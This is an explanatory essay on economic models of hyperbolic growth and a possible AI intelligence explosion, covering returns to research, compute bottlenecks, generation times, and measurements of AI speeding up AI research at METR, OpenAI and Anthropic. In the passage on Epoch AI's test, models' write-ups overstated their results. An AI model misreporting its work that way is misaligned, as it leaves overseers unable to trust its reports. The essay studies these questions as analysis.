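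Kremer tested this on population estimates going back a million years. The growth rate was about 0.52 percentage points higher for each extra billion people, and the result was almost the same using only the data after 200 BC. The fitted line also passed close to zero growth at zero population, as the model predicts. Two trends that both rise for a long time will often correlate like this, so the more interesting test compares societies that had no contact with one another, such as those of Eurasia, the Americas and Australia before 1500. The ones with more land, and so more people at the start, developed technology faster, as the model also predicts, although there are very few such societies to compare.

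At today's population, the same line gives growth of 4.3% a year, about five times the actual rate. Kremer's fuller model explains why growth fell. Population can only grow so fast, so technology eventually grows faster and income per person starts to rise. Rising income first increases the number of surviving children people have, then reduces it once incomes are high, so the wealth created by the loop eventually ends it.

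Kremer was explaining a slowdown that had already begun, which is easier than predicting one. But his explanation shows why three centuries of good fit were such a poor guide to 2026. Growth could stay hyperbolic only while people kept turning higher incomes into larger families, and no one could tell from the curve how long they would. Technology went on improving after 1970, but the hyperbolic growth ended because higher incomes no longer led to larger families.

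### A few exponentials in a row

In "Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes" (2000), the economist Robin Hanson instead fitted two million years of world output with three exponentials, for hunting, farming and industry. Output doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting, 900 years under farming and 15 years under industry. His model has no finite-time singularity. Growth stays at a steady rate until people find a new way of producing things, and then the rate jumps.

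Output grew about 280 times faster under farming than under hunting, and about 60 times faster under industry than under farming. A third jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Hanson thought history only weakly suggested such a jump within a century, and two earlier jumps are very little evidence.

Over a long enough period, a series of exponential eras with jumps between them looks like a smooth hyperbola, so the two readings are hard to separate. The difference shows within an era, where the growth rate should keep rising only if growth is hyperbolic. Yakovenko's results partly support both readings. Population growth accelerated gradually from about 3000 BC to 1700, during the farming era, which counts against a single farming exponential. Around 1700 it switched to a curve about four times as fast, which looks more like one of Hanson's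 jumps. Yakovenko attributes the switch to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels.

These data can support only limited conclusions. Hanson's output series came from DeLong (1998), who took early population figures from Kremer, so Hanson's and Kremer's analyses are not independent. The income estimates DeLong used begin in 1820, and he had to rely on some theory to fill in earlier values. In "Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?" (2020), Ben Garfinkel argued that the early figures are too unreliable to establish a long, smooth acceleration, and that a one-off change around the Industrial Revolution is at least as plausible.

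### World output and the year 2047

Output has grown faster than population because income per person has risen too. According to *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth*, a hyperbola with q = 2 fits estimated world output from year 1 to 1973 almost perfectly.

In "Modeling the Human Trajectory" (2020), David Roodman of the foundation Open Philanthropy added random shocks to the growth equation to account for plagues, wars and luck, which a smooth curve omits. Each shock has lasting effects because later growth starts from the level of output it leaves. The model therefore gives a range of possible futures instead of a single path. Roodman fitted it to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019 and estimated a growth exponent of about 1.55, which means that each doubling of output raised the growth rate by about 46%. The fitted model's median date for infinite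 output was 2047.

Roodman took the prediction of infinite output as a sign that the model left something out, such as natural resources. He found that the economy could collapse instead of exploding once growth used those resources up. He concluded that the world economy may be much less stable than a century of steady growth suggests. He also thought it would be a mistake to dismiss the prediction of infinite output, given how well the model described the past.

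Recent growth, however, had been slower than the model predicted. Without the random shocks, a hyperbola with this exponent grows at a yearly rate of roughly 1.82/(2047 − t), which gives 6.5% in 2019 and 8.7% in 2026, while world output actually grows by about 3% a year. Shocks could explain a slow stretch, so this doesn't refute Roodman's model, but population growth had fallen below its hyperbolic trend in much the same way by the 1980s.

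### Signs of an approaching singularity

In "Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?" (working paper 2015, journal article 2021), the economist William Nordhaus asks what the economy should look like beforehand if computers are about to make growth explode. He does not use long-run curves at all.

The answer depends on how easily computing can replace other inputs, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. Suppose the price of computing halves. With an elasticity of 2, buyers use four times as much and spend twice as much on it. Computing, the fastest-improving part of the economy, then becomes a growing share of it, and growth speeds up. With an elasticity of 0.5, buyers use only 41% more and spend 29% less. Computing then becomes a small part of the economy, and the parts that improve slowly hold back the rest.

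Nordhaus looked for signs of the first case in mainly American data on growth in productivity and wages, capital's share of income, capital per unit of output, and information technology's share of capital. Most of the tests were negative, and productivity growth in particular was not accelerating. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital were both rising, as the theory predicts, but so slowly that any singularity would be many decades away.

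These tests are more informative than another fitted hyperbola because each checks part of a mechanism. Their weakness is that the data come from before ChatGPT, when computers could do far less of what people do. The elasticity could change if AI becomes a closer substitute for human labour.

### Researchers without births

Scott Alexander discusses that possibility in *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019). He accepts that slowing population growth broke the old loop, but suggests that AI could restore it without more births. Better technology would make the economy richer, and the added wealth would fund more AI researchers, who would improve technology further.

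A more general equation, which Kremer adapted from the economist Charles Jones, shows when this works:

dA/dt = g·N^ψ·A^φ

Here N counts researchers, human or artificial. The exponent ψ measures how much extra researchers help, and φ measures whether existing technology makes new discoveries easier or harder. Kremer derived rough values of ψ = 1.2 and φ = 0.4 from modern growth rates and the long-run population record.

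With a fixed number of researchers, technology then grows with an exponent of 0.4, which is slower than exponential growth. If the number of AI researchers the economy can afford instead rises in proportion to A, the exponent becomes 1.2 + 0.4 = 1.6 and growth is hyperbolic again, so Alexander's reply is sound on these numbers.

In this simple version, the loop is hyperbolic only if ψ + φ, the exponent with AI researchers, is greater than 1. In "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that the American economy needed ever more researchers to keep productivity growing at the same rate. Their estimate for the whole economy corresponds to ψ = 1 and φ of about −2.1, which gives an exponent of about −1.1. Technology then improves more and more slowly even though the number of researchers keeps rising. The condition for hyperbolic growth is easier to meet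 if AI does ordinary work as well as research, because the economy can then expand its workforce by building more machines.

Many copies of one model might also pursue the same ideas, which would lower ψ. The new loop has an advantage over the old one, because factories can make chips much faster than parents can raise researchers. But it could break if there weren't enough electricity or investors willing to pay for the chips, or if a government stopped the expansion.

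The loop restarts only when ideas produced by AI raise output enough to pay for more AI researchers. Spending on AI alone doesn't show that this has happened, because investors may be buying chips with money earned elsewhere. This year's mathematical proofs show that AI can produce ideas, but proofs bring in little money for chips, and world output is not yet growing faster. If Alexander is right, the growth rate should rise well before the level of output looks unusual. A narrower loop, in which AI improves AI, could start sooner because it doesn't depend on growth across the whole economy.

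## Models of AI that speeds up AI research

In this narrower loop, AI systems do the research that makes AI software more efficient, and each improvement lets the same chips do more research. Economists study it with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995, applied to software instead of the whole economy:

dA/dt = c·L^λ·A^(1−β)

Here A is software efficiency, the amount of AI work that a given amount of computing power can do. L is research labour, and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers helps. It is normally below 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves.

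### When the loop feeds itself

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, K. Doubling the software's efficiency lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers, so L = K·A. Putting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = c·K^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

The growth exponent is therefore p = 1 + λ − β. Growth is hyperbolic if λ is greater than β, exponential if the two are equal, and slower than exponential if λ is smaller. Economists usually state the condition as a ratio, the returns to research:

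r = λ/β

Growth is hyperbolic when r exceeds 1. r is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles, while both grow at steady rates. At r = 1.2, doubling the input multiplies efficiency by 2.3. The same chips can then run 2.3 times as many AI researchers, more than enough to double the input again. At r = 0.83, the gain is only 1.8-fold, so each round of progress adds less research capacity than the next one needs.

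| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = β | λ = 0.5, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to research (r) | 1.2 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Growth exponent (p) | 1.1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 93% | 100% | 107% |
| First doubling ends | month 6 | month 6 | month 6 |
| Tenth doubling ends | month 45 | month 60 | month 84 |
| Twentieth doubling ends | month 67 | month 120 | month 251 |
| Infinite efficiency | month 90 | never | never |

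Swapping two similar numbers completely changes the outcome, but the difference emerges slowly. The second doubling ends only about 25 days earlier in the left-hand column than in the right-hand one.

r determines whether growth speeds up, but how quickly it speeds up depends on the difference between λ and β. With λ = 0.12 and β = 0.1, r is still 1.2, yet each doubling is only 1.4% shorter than the last, and the singularity moves from month 90 to about 36 years away.

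Good's explosion is therefore not certain even if AI takes over all of AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that progress could still slow down if the difficulty of finding ideas rose quickly enough.

### Estimates of r

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input. This works when both have grown steadily for a long time, because L^λ and A^β must then grow at the same pace. Otherwise the estimate can be badly wrong, as Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) show in *Estimating Idea Production* with the chess program Stockfish. Its efficiency grew by 55% a year, and the number of tests its developers ran grew by 23%, which gives r = 2.4. When they fitted the full equation to 255 measurements of Stockfish's efficiency, they got r = 0.83, which is below the threshold.

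Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of progress for each of four other kinds of software. They used the number of people publishing papers on the subject as the research input, started from a very wide range of possible values for r, and narrowed that range using the single rate. Some of the rates were rough. For SAT solvers, which decide whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, the rate came from combining a paper that attributed at least as much progress to algorithms as to hardware with the rule of thumb that hardware performance doubles every two years.

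In Forethought's 2025 report *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared software progress in several fields with growth in the number of human researchers. They concluded that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, which would put r above 1. Later that year, Ho and Whitfill made separate estimates for language models and computer vision in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They called the evidence for r above 1 suggestive but highly uncertain.

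*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that most of these studies measure the wrong kind of efficiency. They measure how much computing power it takes to train a model, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how much it takes to use one. Tadepalli relied mainly on the falling price of reaching a fixed score on a science test, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. He averaged the resulting estimate with three estimates based on training, which gave efficiency growth of 0.92 a year on a logarithmic scale. Dividing this by growth in research staff of 0.86 gives r = 1.07.

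| Estimate | Field | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Erdil and colleagues | SAT solvers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | none given | 1 to 4 |
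| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mostly language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the ranges include 1, so they don't settle whether the loop would speed up or fizzle out. The estimates are still well above the figure for the whole American economy, which is about 0.3. That figure assumes that the number of researchers affects productivity, but Erdil and colleagues found that the American data can't rule out that it has no effect.

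The estimate of r depends more on the choice of efficiency measure than on the statistics. Tadepalli's method would give r = 1.4 using only the price of running models. It would give 2.7 using an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues that improvements of every kind add up to a tenfold gain each year. One of Tadepalli's four sources counts only improvements that help models of any size and finds a gain of about 2.6-fold between 2012 and 2023, which gives r = 0.1.

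That last source attributes a further 2,700-fold gain to changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. Such gains might soon run out in a software-only explosion, in which by definition nobody adds chips. Cunningham and colleagues reply that researchers may have found improvements suited to large runs because their employers were paying for ever larger runs, and that on fixed hardware they would have looked for other kinds of improvement.

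### Experiments need chips

AI researchers test their ideas by training models. If the amount of hardware were fixed, a huge number of AI researchers would have to share the same chips. How much this slows them depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power. This elasticity is high if thinking harder about which experiments to run is nearly as good as running more of them, and close to zero if every idea needs its own large test.

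Suppose one unit of labour and one unit of computing power produce one unit of research effort, and the two inputs have equal weight. The table shows how research effort changes as labour grows and computing power stays fixed.

| Labour | Research effort, σ = 0.5 | Research effort, σ = 1 | Research effort, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
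| 1,000 | 2 | 32 | 266 |

At σ = 0.5, no amount of extra labour can more than double the research effort. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) derives the conditions under which the loop produces hyperbolic growth for different values of σ. If σ is above 1, the condition is still r > 1. If σ is exactly 1, labour's weight in research also matters. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, that weight would have to exceed five-sixths. If σ is below 1, growth is hyperbolic only if β is negative, which means that ideas get easier to find as software improves. A constant team of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

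One estimate of σ uses data on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded as computing got cheaper relative to wages. If companies can easily replace labour with computing, they should buy much more computing per employee when its relative price falls. The data, which cover parts of 2014 to 2024, gave σ = 2.58, so labour and computing looked like good substitutes.

But a bigger model also needs bigger experiments. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu measured computing power by the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the scale of its best models. These experiments have become more expensive. The estimate fell to −0.10, which is impossible in their economic model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. In this version, extra labour doesn't help without extra experiments.

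The data can't show which of the two is correct. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had figures for the split between research and training at only one company in one year. They assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. It wouldn't matter if the true ratio were some other constant, but any constant ratio means that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and the second version depends on that number. The first version has better data, but if it were correct, taking the size of training runs into account shouldn't have changed the answer.

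Eth and Davidson answer the bottleneck argument by saying that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. This works if researchers can keep learning from experiments of a fixed size, but not if experiments have to keep up with the best models. In that case, a better algorithm improves the experimental models and the best models equally, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same.

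AI might instead learn more from small experiments. A researcher who can predict how an idea will work at full scale from a test a thousandth of the size can run a thousand tests with the compute needed for one full-scale test. If AI systems were better than people at such predictions, and kept improving, the bottleneck would ease. No one has a good estimate of how much better they might be.

Companies could measure the bottleneck directly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing power or, more cheaply, asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

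The stock of chips can also grow, because better AI brings in revenue and investment that pay for more of them. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the strengths of the loops add up, so a software loop with a strength of 0.6 and a financial loop with a strength of 0.5 can together sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone. The financial loop is slower, though, because companies have to sell products or raise money before they can buy chips.

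### The tasks that are left for people

The substitution L = K·A assumes that AI can do every part of the research. If AI can do only nine-tenths of it and the remaining tenth is indispensable, then no matter how fast AI does its share, the human researchers can at most move to that tenth and do it ten times as fast. Economists call this a Baumol effect, in which the parts of a process that don't improve come to determine the speed of the whole.

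Tadepalli builds this into the model by separating efficiency from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. If s is the share left for people and σ now measures how easily one task can make up for another, research can speed up by a factor of at most

1/s^(1/(1−σ))

| Share of tasks AI can do | Largest speed-up, σ = 0 | Largest speed-up, σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 6 |
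| 90% | 10 | about 370 |
| 99% | 100 | about 130,000 |

Research approaches these ceilings only if AI labour is practically unlimited. For an explosion, s must keep shrinking fast enough to raise the ceiling, and efficiency must keep growing fast enough to supply the labour. Better capability alone isn't enough because it spreads the same amount of AI labour over more tasks.

No one has a list of all AI research tasks, so Tadepalli used METR's time horizons to estimate how fast s is shrinking. Under the baseline assumptions, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining work. That gives a return on capability of 3.45, far above the threshold of 1, while the return on efficiency is only slightly above it at 1.07. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of draws. Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as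 the probability of an explosion.

The capability estimate is less certain than the gap between 3.45 and 1 suggests. The 60% figure comes from the lengths of 96 tasks that METR chose because it could time people on them and score the results. If real research contains more long projects, each doubling automates less, down to 30% at the bottom of Tadepalli's range. Tasks that need judgement may also be hard to automate, whatever their length.

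The model also leaves out two large effects, one that would slow progress and one that would speed it up. It doesn't include experiments, so the chip bottleneck can't slow progress in the model. It counts AI with better research judgement than any person only as a gain in efficiency, though some forecasters expect such judgement to drive the explosion.

### Running out of improvements

The exponent β already accounts for improvements gradually becoming harder to find, but a constant β implies that there is always another one to find. Some improvements can happen only once. Researchers have already removed duplicated text from training data and corrected the balance between model size and the amount of data. If a program uses 50% of a chip's capacity, further research can at most double that use.

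Cunningham and colleagues show how such limits can produce a temporary growth spurt. If a model needs two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them, then even eliminating that process's share would only halve the total. Researchers may find that the condition for self-sustaining acceleration holds during the spurt, and later find that it no longer does. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, and least where checking takes many, such as designing a new architecture.

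Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, distinguishes the limits of intelligence itself from several lower limits that an intelligence explosion could reach first. The best possible neural network might be far less capable than the best possible algorithm, the best silicon chip might fall far short of what physics allows, and training data might lack information that an AI system can't work out by reasoning. A system could get past some of these limits, for example by inventing a different kind of chip, but building the factories would take time. Intelligence explosions that started from different systems might therefore plateau at very different levels of intelligence.

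### The time around the loop

Ord also questions the use of a differential equation, which assumes that every tiny improvement immediately helps produce the next one. In practice, someone has to design, train and deploy an improved model before it can do any research. Ord calls this delay the generation time.

Suppose a system's ability starts at 1 and each generation adds the square of its current ability. The corresponding differential equation, dA/dt = A², gives hyperbolic growth. If one unit of time is six months, ability becomes infinite at month 6. But if ability increases only when a new generation is finished, once every six months, it grows as follows.

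| Month | Ability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 |
| 12 | 6 |
| 18 | 42 |
| 24 | 1,806 |
| 30 | about 3.3 million |

This is faster than any exponential, but ability never reaches infinity, because only a finite number of generations fit between any two dates and each one adds a finite amount, however large. Ability can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generations get shorter. If each takes half as long as the last, infinitely many fit into a finite time, and ability goes to infinity even if each generation adds only 1.

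Ord proves that any loop with separate generations has a finite-time singularity only if the gains add up without limit and the generation times shrink so quickly that their sum is finite. If the nth generation takes 12/n months, for example, the times approach zero, but too slowly for their sum to be finite.

Some loops can take only seconds, as when an AI agent rewrites the instructions and tools around itself, but Ord expects limited gains from this unless the underlying model also improves. Pretraining a better model takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. Eth and Davidson argue that more efficient training would keep shortening the loop. Ord accepts that the time per generation could fall a long way but thinks each kind of loop has a minimum length. Once a loop reaches that minimum, a constant percentage gain per generation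 produces exponential growth.

Ord therefore considers it plausible that capability will first grow exponentially at the pace of human research, then accelerate as AI takes over the research and generation times fall. Growth would then become exponential again, at the much faster pace of machines, and finally level off. A hyperbola might fit data from the accelerating phase well, but the singularity it implies would never occur.

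The process could be fast even without a singularity. If the shortest possible loop took a week and each loop doubled efficiency, growth would be only exponential, but efficiency would rise more than a quadrillionfold in a year. The theorem therefore gives much more reason to distrust forecasts of a singularity on a particular date than to expect people to have time to react.

Whether growth reaches infinity depends on how the loop behaves at every future level of ability. Measuring r above 1 today is therefore evidence for an explosion but not proof of one, and measuring r below 1 doesn't rule one out.

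### How a hyperbola can end in a short burst

On fixed hardware, the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to A^(λ−β). With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the equation is hyperbolic, but efficiency has to improve ten-billion-fold before its growth rate rises tenfold. If the improvements run out after a thousandfold gain, the growth rate only about doubles, and the equation's singularity has almost no effect on the outcome.

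The initial jump can matter far more. Eth and Davidson expect that soon after AI can do all of AI research, companies will be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers. If this multiplies research labour by 1,000 and λ = 0.5, research immediately speeds up about 32-fold, and a doubling that used to take six months takes about six days.

If β is 0.6, r is below 1 and each doubling takes 7% longer than the last, so the loop never reaches a mathematical singularity. Ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, still take less than three months, compared with at least five years at the old rate. The calculation assumes that research needs only labour, so shortages of computing power for experiments could make the initial jump considerably smaller.

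Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), combine r with the initial speed-up, the penalty for working in parallel and the distance to the limits of software. They guess there is about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress will happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress will. Their inputs are largely judgements, and their values of r draw heavily on the same 2024 estimates as Eth and Davidson's, so the two studies don't independently confirm each other.

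### Steady growth with a strong loop

Capability can also grow exponentially while AI contributes heavily to its own improvement. Suppose r is 0.8 and research labour grows by 10% a year through hiring alone. Efficiency then grows by 8% a year. If AI does the research instead and the number of chips grows by 10% a year, every gain in efficiency adds to the labour as well. The steady growth rate g must satisfy

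g = 0.8·(10% + g)

so g is 40% a year. The loop makes progress five times as fast, but the doubling time is constant. Growth accelerates while AI is taking over the work and then settles at the new rate. It would fade if companies stopped adding chips. A steady exponential is therefore poor evidence that the loop is weak, and a single acceleration is poor evidence that the loop will explode.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate how close the present loop is to sustaining itself. They took r to be 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both roughly tripled each year. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the loop to sustain an acceleration without more chips or people, those 4.5 points must roughly double research effort, or raise it by about 15% per point. Anthropic staff's estimate of how much AI helps them implies about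 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think even that is too high.

The result depends heavily on r. If r is 1.89, as Ho and Whitfill estimate for language models, the threshold is about 8% per point, and the loop would already just meet it if the staff's estimate were right. Cunningham and colleagues think recent points have added more to research than earlier ones did, so an average over past models may understate the loop's current strength.

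The loop might also speed up some abilities and not others. AI only has to get better at finding more efficient algorithms to sustain the loop, and that work is easier to check than most. Cunningham and colleagues think such a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near future than a broad one. Algorithmic efficiency could then grow hyperbolically for a time while AI's usefulness in medicine, law or management kept improving at its old pace.

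## Measurements of AI's effect on AI research

METR and several AI companies have tried to measure whether AI is already speeding up AI research. Their results are easy to misread, because speeding up individual researchers is different from speeding up a whole laboratory, and both are different from raising the growth rate of AI capability.

Suppose a new coding agent lets researchers do in one day what used to take them three. Their laboratory's overall progress speeds up by less than that, because experiments still take as long on the same chips. If the laboratory now progresses 1.8 times as fast, capability that used to double every 12 months doubles every 6.7 months. As long as nothing else changes, the doubling time stays at 6.7 months, so growth is still exponential, only faster.

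Hyperbolic growth requires the growth rate to keep rising with capability, so each new generation of models has to speed up the laboratory's research further. Showing this requires measuring the pace of that research at several levels of capability. Most researchers have instead measured how fast people work, which is easier.

### How much faster people work

METR ran its first trial between February and June 2025, randomly deciding for each task whether experienced open-source developers could use AI. The developers took about 20% longer when they could use AI, but thought it had made them about 20% faster.

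METR began a larger trial that August, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) call its results unreliable in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. A growing number of developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. These developers are probably the ones AI helps most, so the trial is likely to underestimate the speed-up. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it couldn't reliably time developers who ran several agents at once.

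A newer design avoids the refusals by giving everyone AI. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. They had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, which gives an existing model further training. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

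The pilot covers only one task, which is unusually easy to score. It also compares two models, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with no AI. And when extra work brings diminishing returns, a big difference in time can mean a small difference in results. If each doubling of working time cut the script's running time by 10%, a group that worked 1.8 times as fast would end the day with a script only about 9% quicker. Still, METR could repeat the experiment with every new model, and the results would show whether the speed-ups are getting larger.

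Surveys cover whole jobs instead of single tasks, but they rely on people's sense of their own speed, which was wrong in the 2025 trial. METR asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed the value of their work, and the median estimates were between 1.4 and 2 times. In March 2026, the median estimate among Anthropic's staff was that AI had multiplied their output by 4. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the staff survey cited there provided little evidence, partly because of the sample size and how the questions were framed.

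People also use "speed-up" to mean different things. If an agent takes one hour to build a chart that would have taken a worker 20 hours by hand, the worker is 20 times as fast at that task. But nobody would have spent 20 hours on the chart, so it may be worth less than an hour of ordinary work.

The same problem affects counts of code. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and added that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) worked out what the figure might imply for research as a whole. In the simplest version,

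U = M^β

where U is how much more a researcher accomplishes, M is the increase in code, and β is the share of time that researchers used to spend coding. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is 2.83.

This version assumes that coding and other work can partly replace each other. How easily they do so hardly affects U, which stays between 2.75 and 2.91 over a wide range of assumptions. If other work had been a strict bottleneck, researchers would have moved their time to it, and code output could at most have doubled. U depends much more on the choice of β, falling to 1.9 at β = 0.3 and rising to 4.3 at β = 0.7.

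If AI speeds up routine code more than important code, Kwa's estimate drops to between 2.3 and 2.7. If AI also writes 1.83 times as many lines for the same job, a rough estimate from METR's 2025 trial, the range drops to between 1.84 and 2.08. Kwa settles on about 2.5 and notes that others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

Getting from researchers to the laboratory takes another assumption. Kwa uses a formula suggested by Ryan Greenblatt, in which

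laboratory speed-up = (labour speed-up)^0.55 × (growth in computing power)^0.45

If computing power stays the same, making researchers 2.83 times as fast makes the laboratory 1.77 times as fast. Researchers would have to be 3.5 times as fast to double the laboratory's pace. The exponents behind these figures are a guess about how much experiments slow research.

### What agents finish inside the companies

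OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, gives the most detailed company figures. By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, they had run for less time than people worked. The median researcher used over $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and a researcher at the 90th percentile over $7,000.

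Running time and spending are inputs, and they could grow without much effect on research. OpenAI also found that researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since it started counting in January 2025, but its computing power had also grown considerably. Agents wrote code, monitored training runs and solved technical problems so well that one support team stopped holding help sessions, but they did very little high-level planning.

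OpenAI had an AI system judge which past tasks had succeeded and estimate how long each would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* post (18 November 2026) reported that agents finished 46% of the delegated tasks that take people two to four hours.

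OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition includes no minimum success rate, so a 46% success rate on much shorter tasks doesn't contradict OpenAI's claim.

Naam's argument that benchmark trends are misleading is based on these reports. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives September's best models an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which puts the internal horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes. Comparing comparable models reduces the ratios to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

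A constant 33-fold gap would only delay the trend, by 18 months if horizons double every 3.6 months. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend from June to October, which matters more for the shape of the curve. The slower growth may be partly due to researchers giving agents more ambitious work. If tasks of a given length have become harder, the measured horizon can stay low while the agents improve.

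The conversion to an 80% horizon is a more likely source of error in the extrapolation than ECI, the index behind it, because METR's own 80% figures depend on the shape of a two-parameter curve. One objection to Naam is that ECI is unsuitable for this purpose, but it would have to be wrong by 21 points, or a year and a half of progress, to produce a 33-fold error at the earlier conversion of about 4.2 points per doubling.

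Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies Naam studied. Anthropic hasn't published comparable data, but its best public model roughly ties with OpenAI's on ECI. On Anthropic's own index, its unreleased November model leads GPT-6.2 Astra by only 10 points.

The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. Researchers sometimes ask for things that nobody could do, because the idea doesn't work or the data they need don't exist, but METR's tasks are ones that people can complete. We can extend the earlier example, in which a model has a 50% horizon of 64 minutes, by supposing that some share of the tasks at every length is impossible.

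| Share of impossible tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 10% | 50 minutes | 5.8 minutes |
| 15% | 42 minutes | 2.6 minutes |
| 19% | 37 minutes | 24 seconds |
| 20% or more | 36 minutes or less | none |

At 19%, the 80% horizon is about 32 times too short, which is nearly all of Naam's smaller gap. An 80% horizon measured on real work may therefore reflect the tasks more than the model.

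But impossible tasks can't explain the whole gap, because they have much less effect on the 50% horizon. OpenAI's 46% success rate suggests that its agents' 50% horizon is at most about three hours, still less than a tenth of GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about a working week on METR's tasks. Naam is probably right that real research is much harder for agents than benchmark tasks of the same length, even if the ratios of 33 and 41 exaggerate the difference.

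### Research without human direction

OpenAI's agents take their instructions from people. In models of an intelligence explosion, AI must eventually find good ideas by itself, and it has done worse in tests of this ability.

In "Can AI automate AI R&D yet?" (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already seen the human method.

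Epoch AI's standard was demanding because it compared the models with a method that had worked, and most ideas that human researchers try fail. A company could also run hundreds of such attempts and keep the best. That would work only if it could identify the best one without spending much, which is harder when models exaggerate their results.

"Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?" (Kirgis et al., July 2026) tested agents on two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, but the outcome fits METR's finding that models design poor evaluations and Anthropic's statement in April that AI was speeding up its engineering more than its research judgement. The same month, METR reported that agents could already complete some programming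 tasks that take people weeks.

AI that is good at engineering but poor at choosing what to build can still speed up a laboratory considerably, because researchers spend much of their time on engineering. The Baumol effect limits the speed-up, because people still have to choose research directions and judge results.

### The pace of whole laboratories

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the most direct measurement of a laboratory's pace. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on it. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, but lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems and unreleased models.

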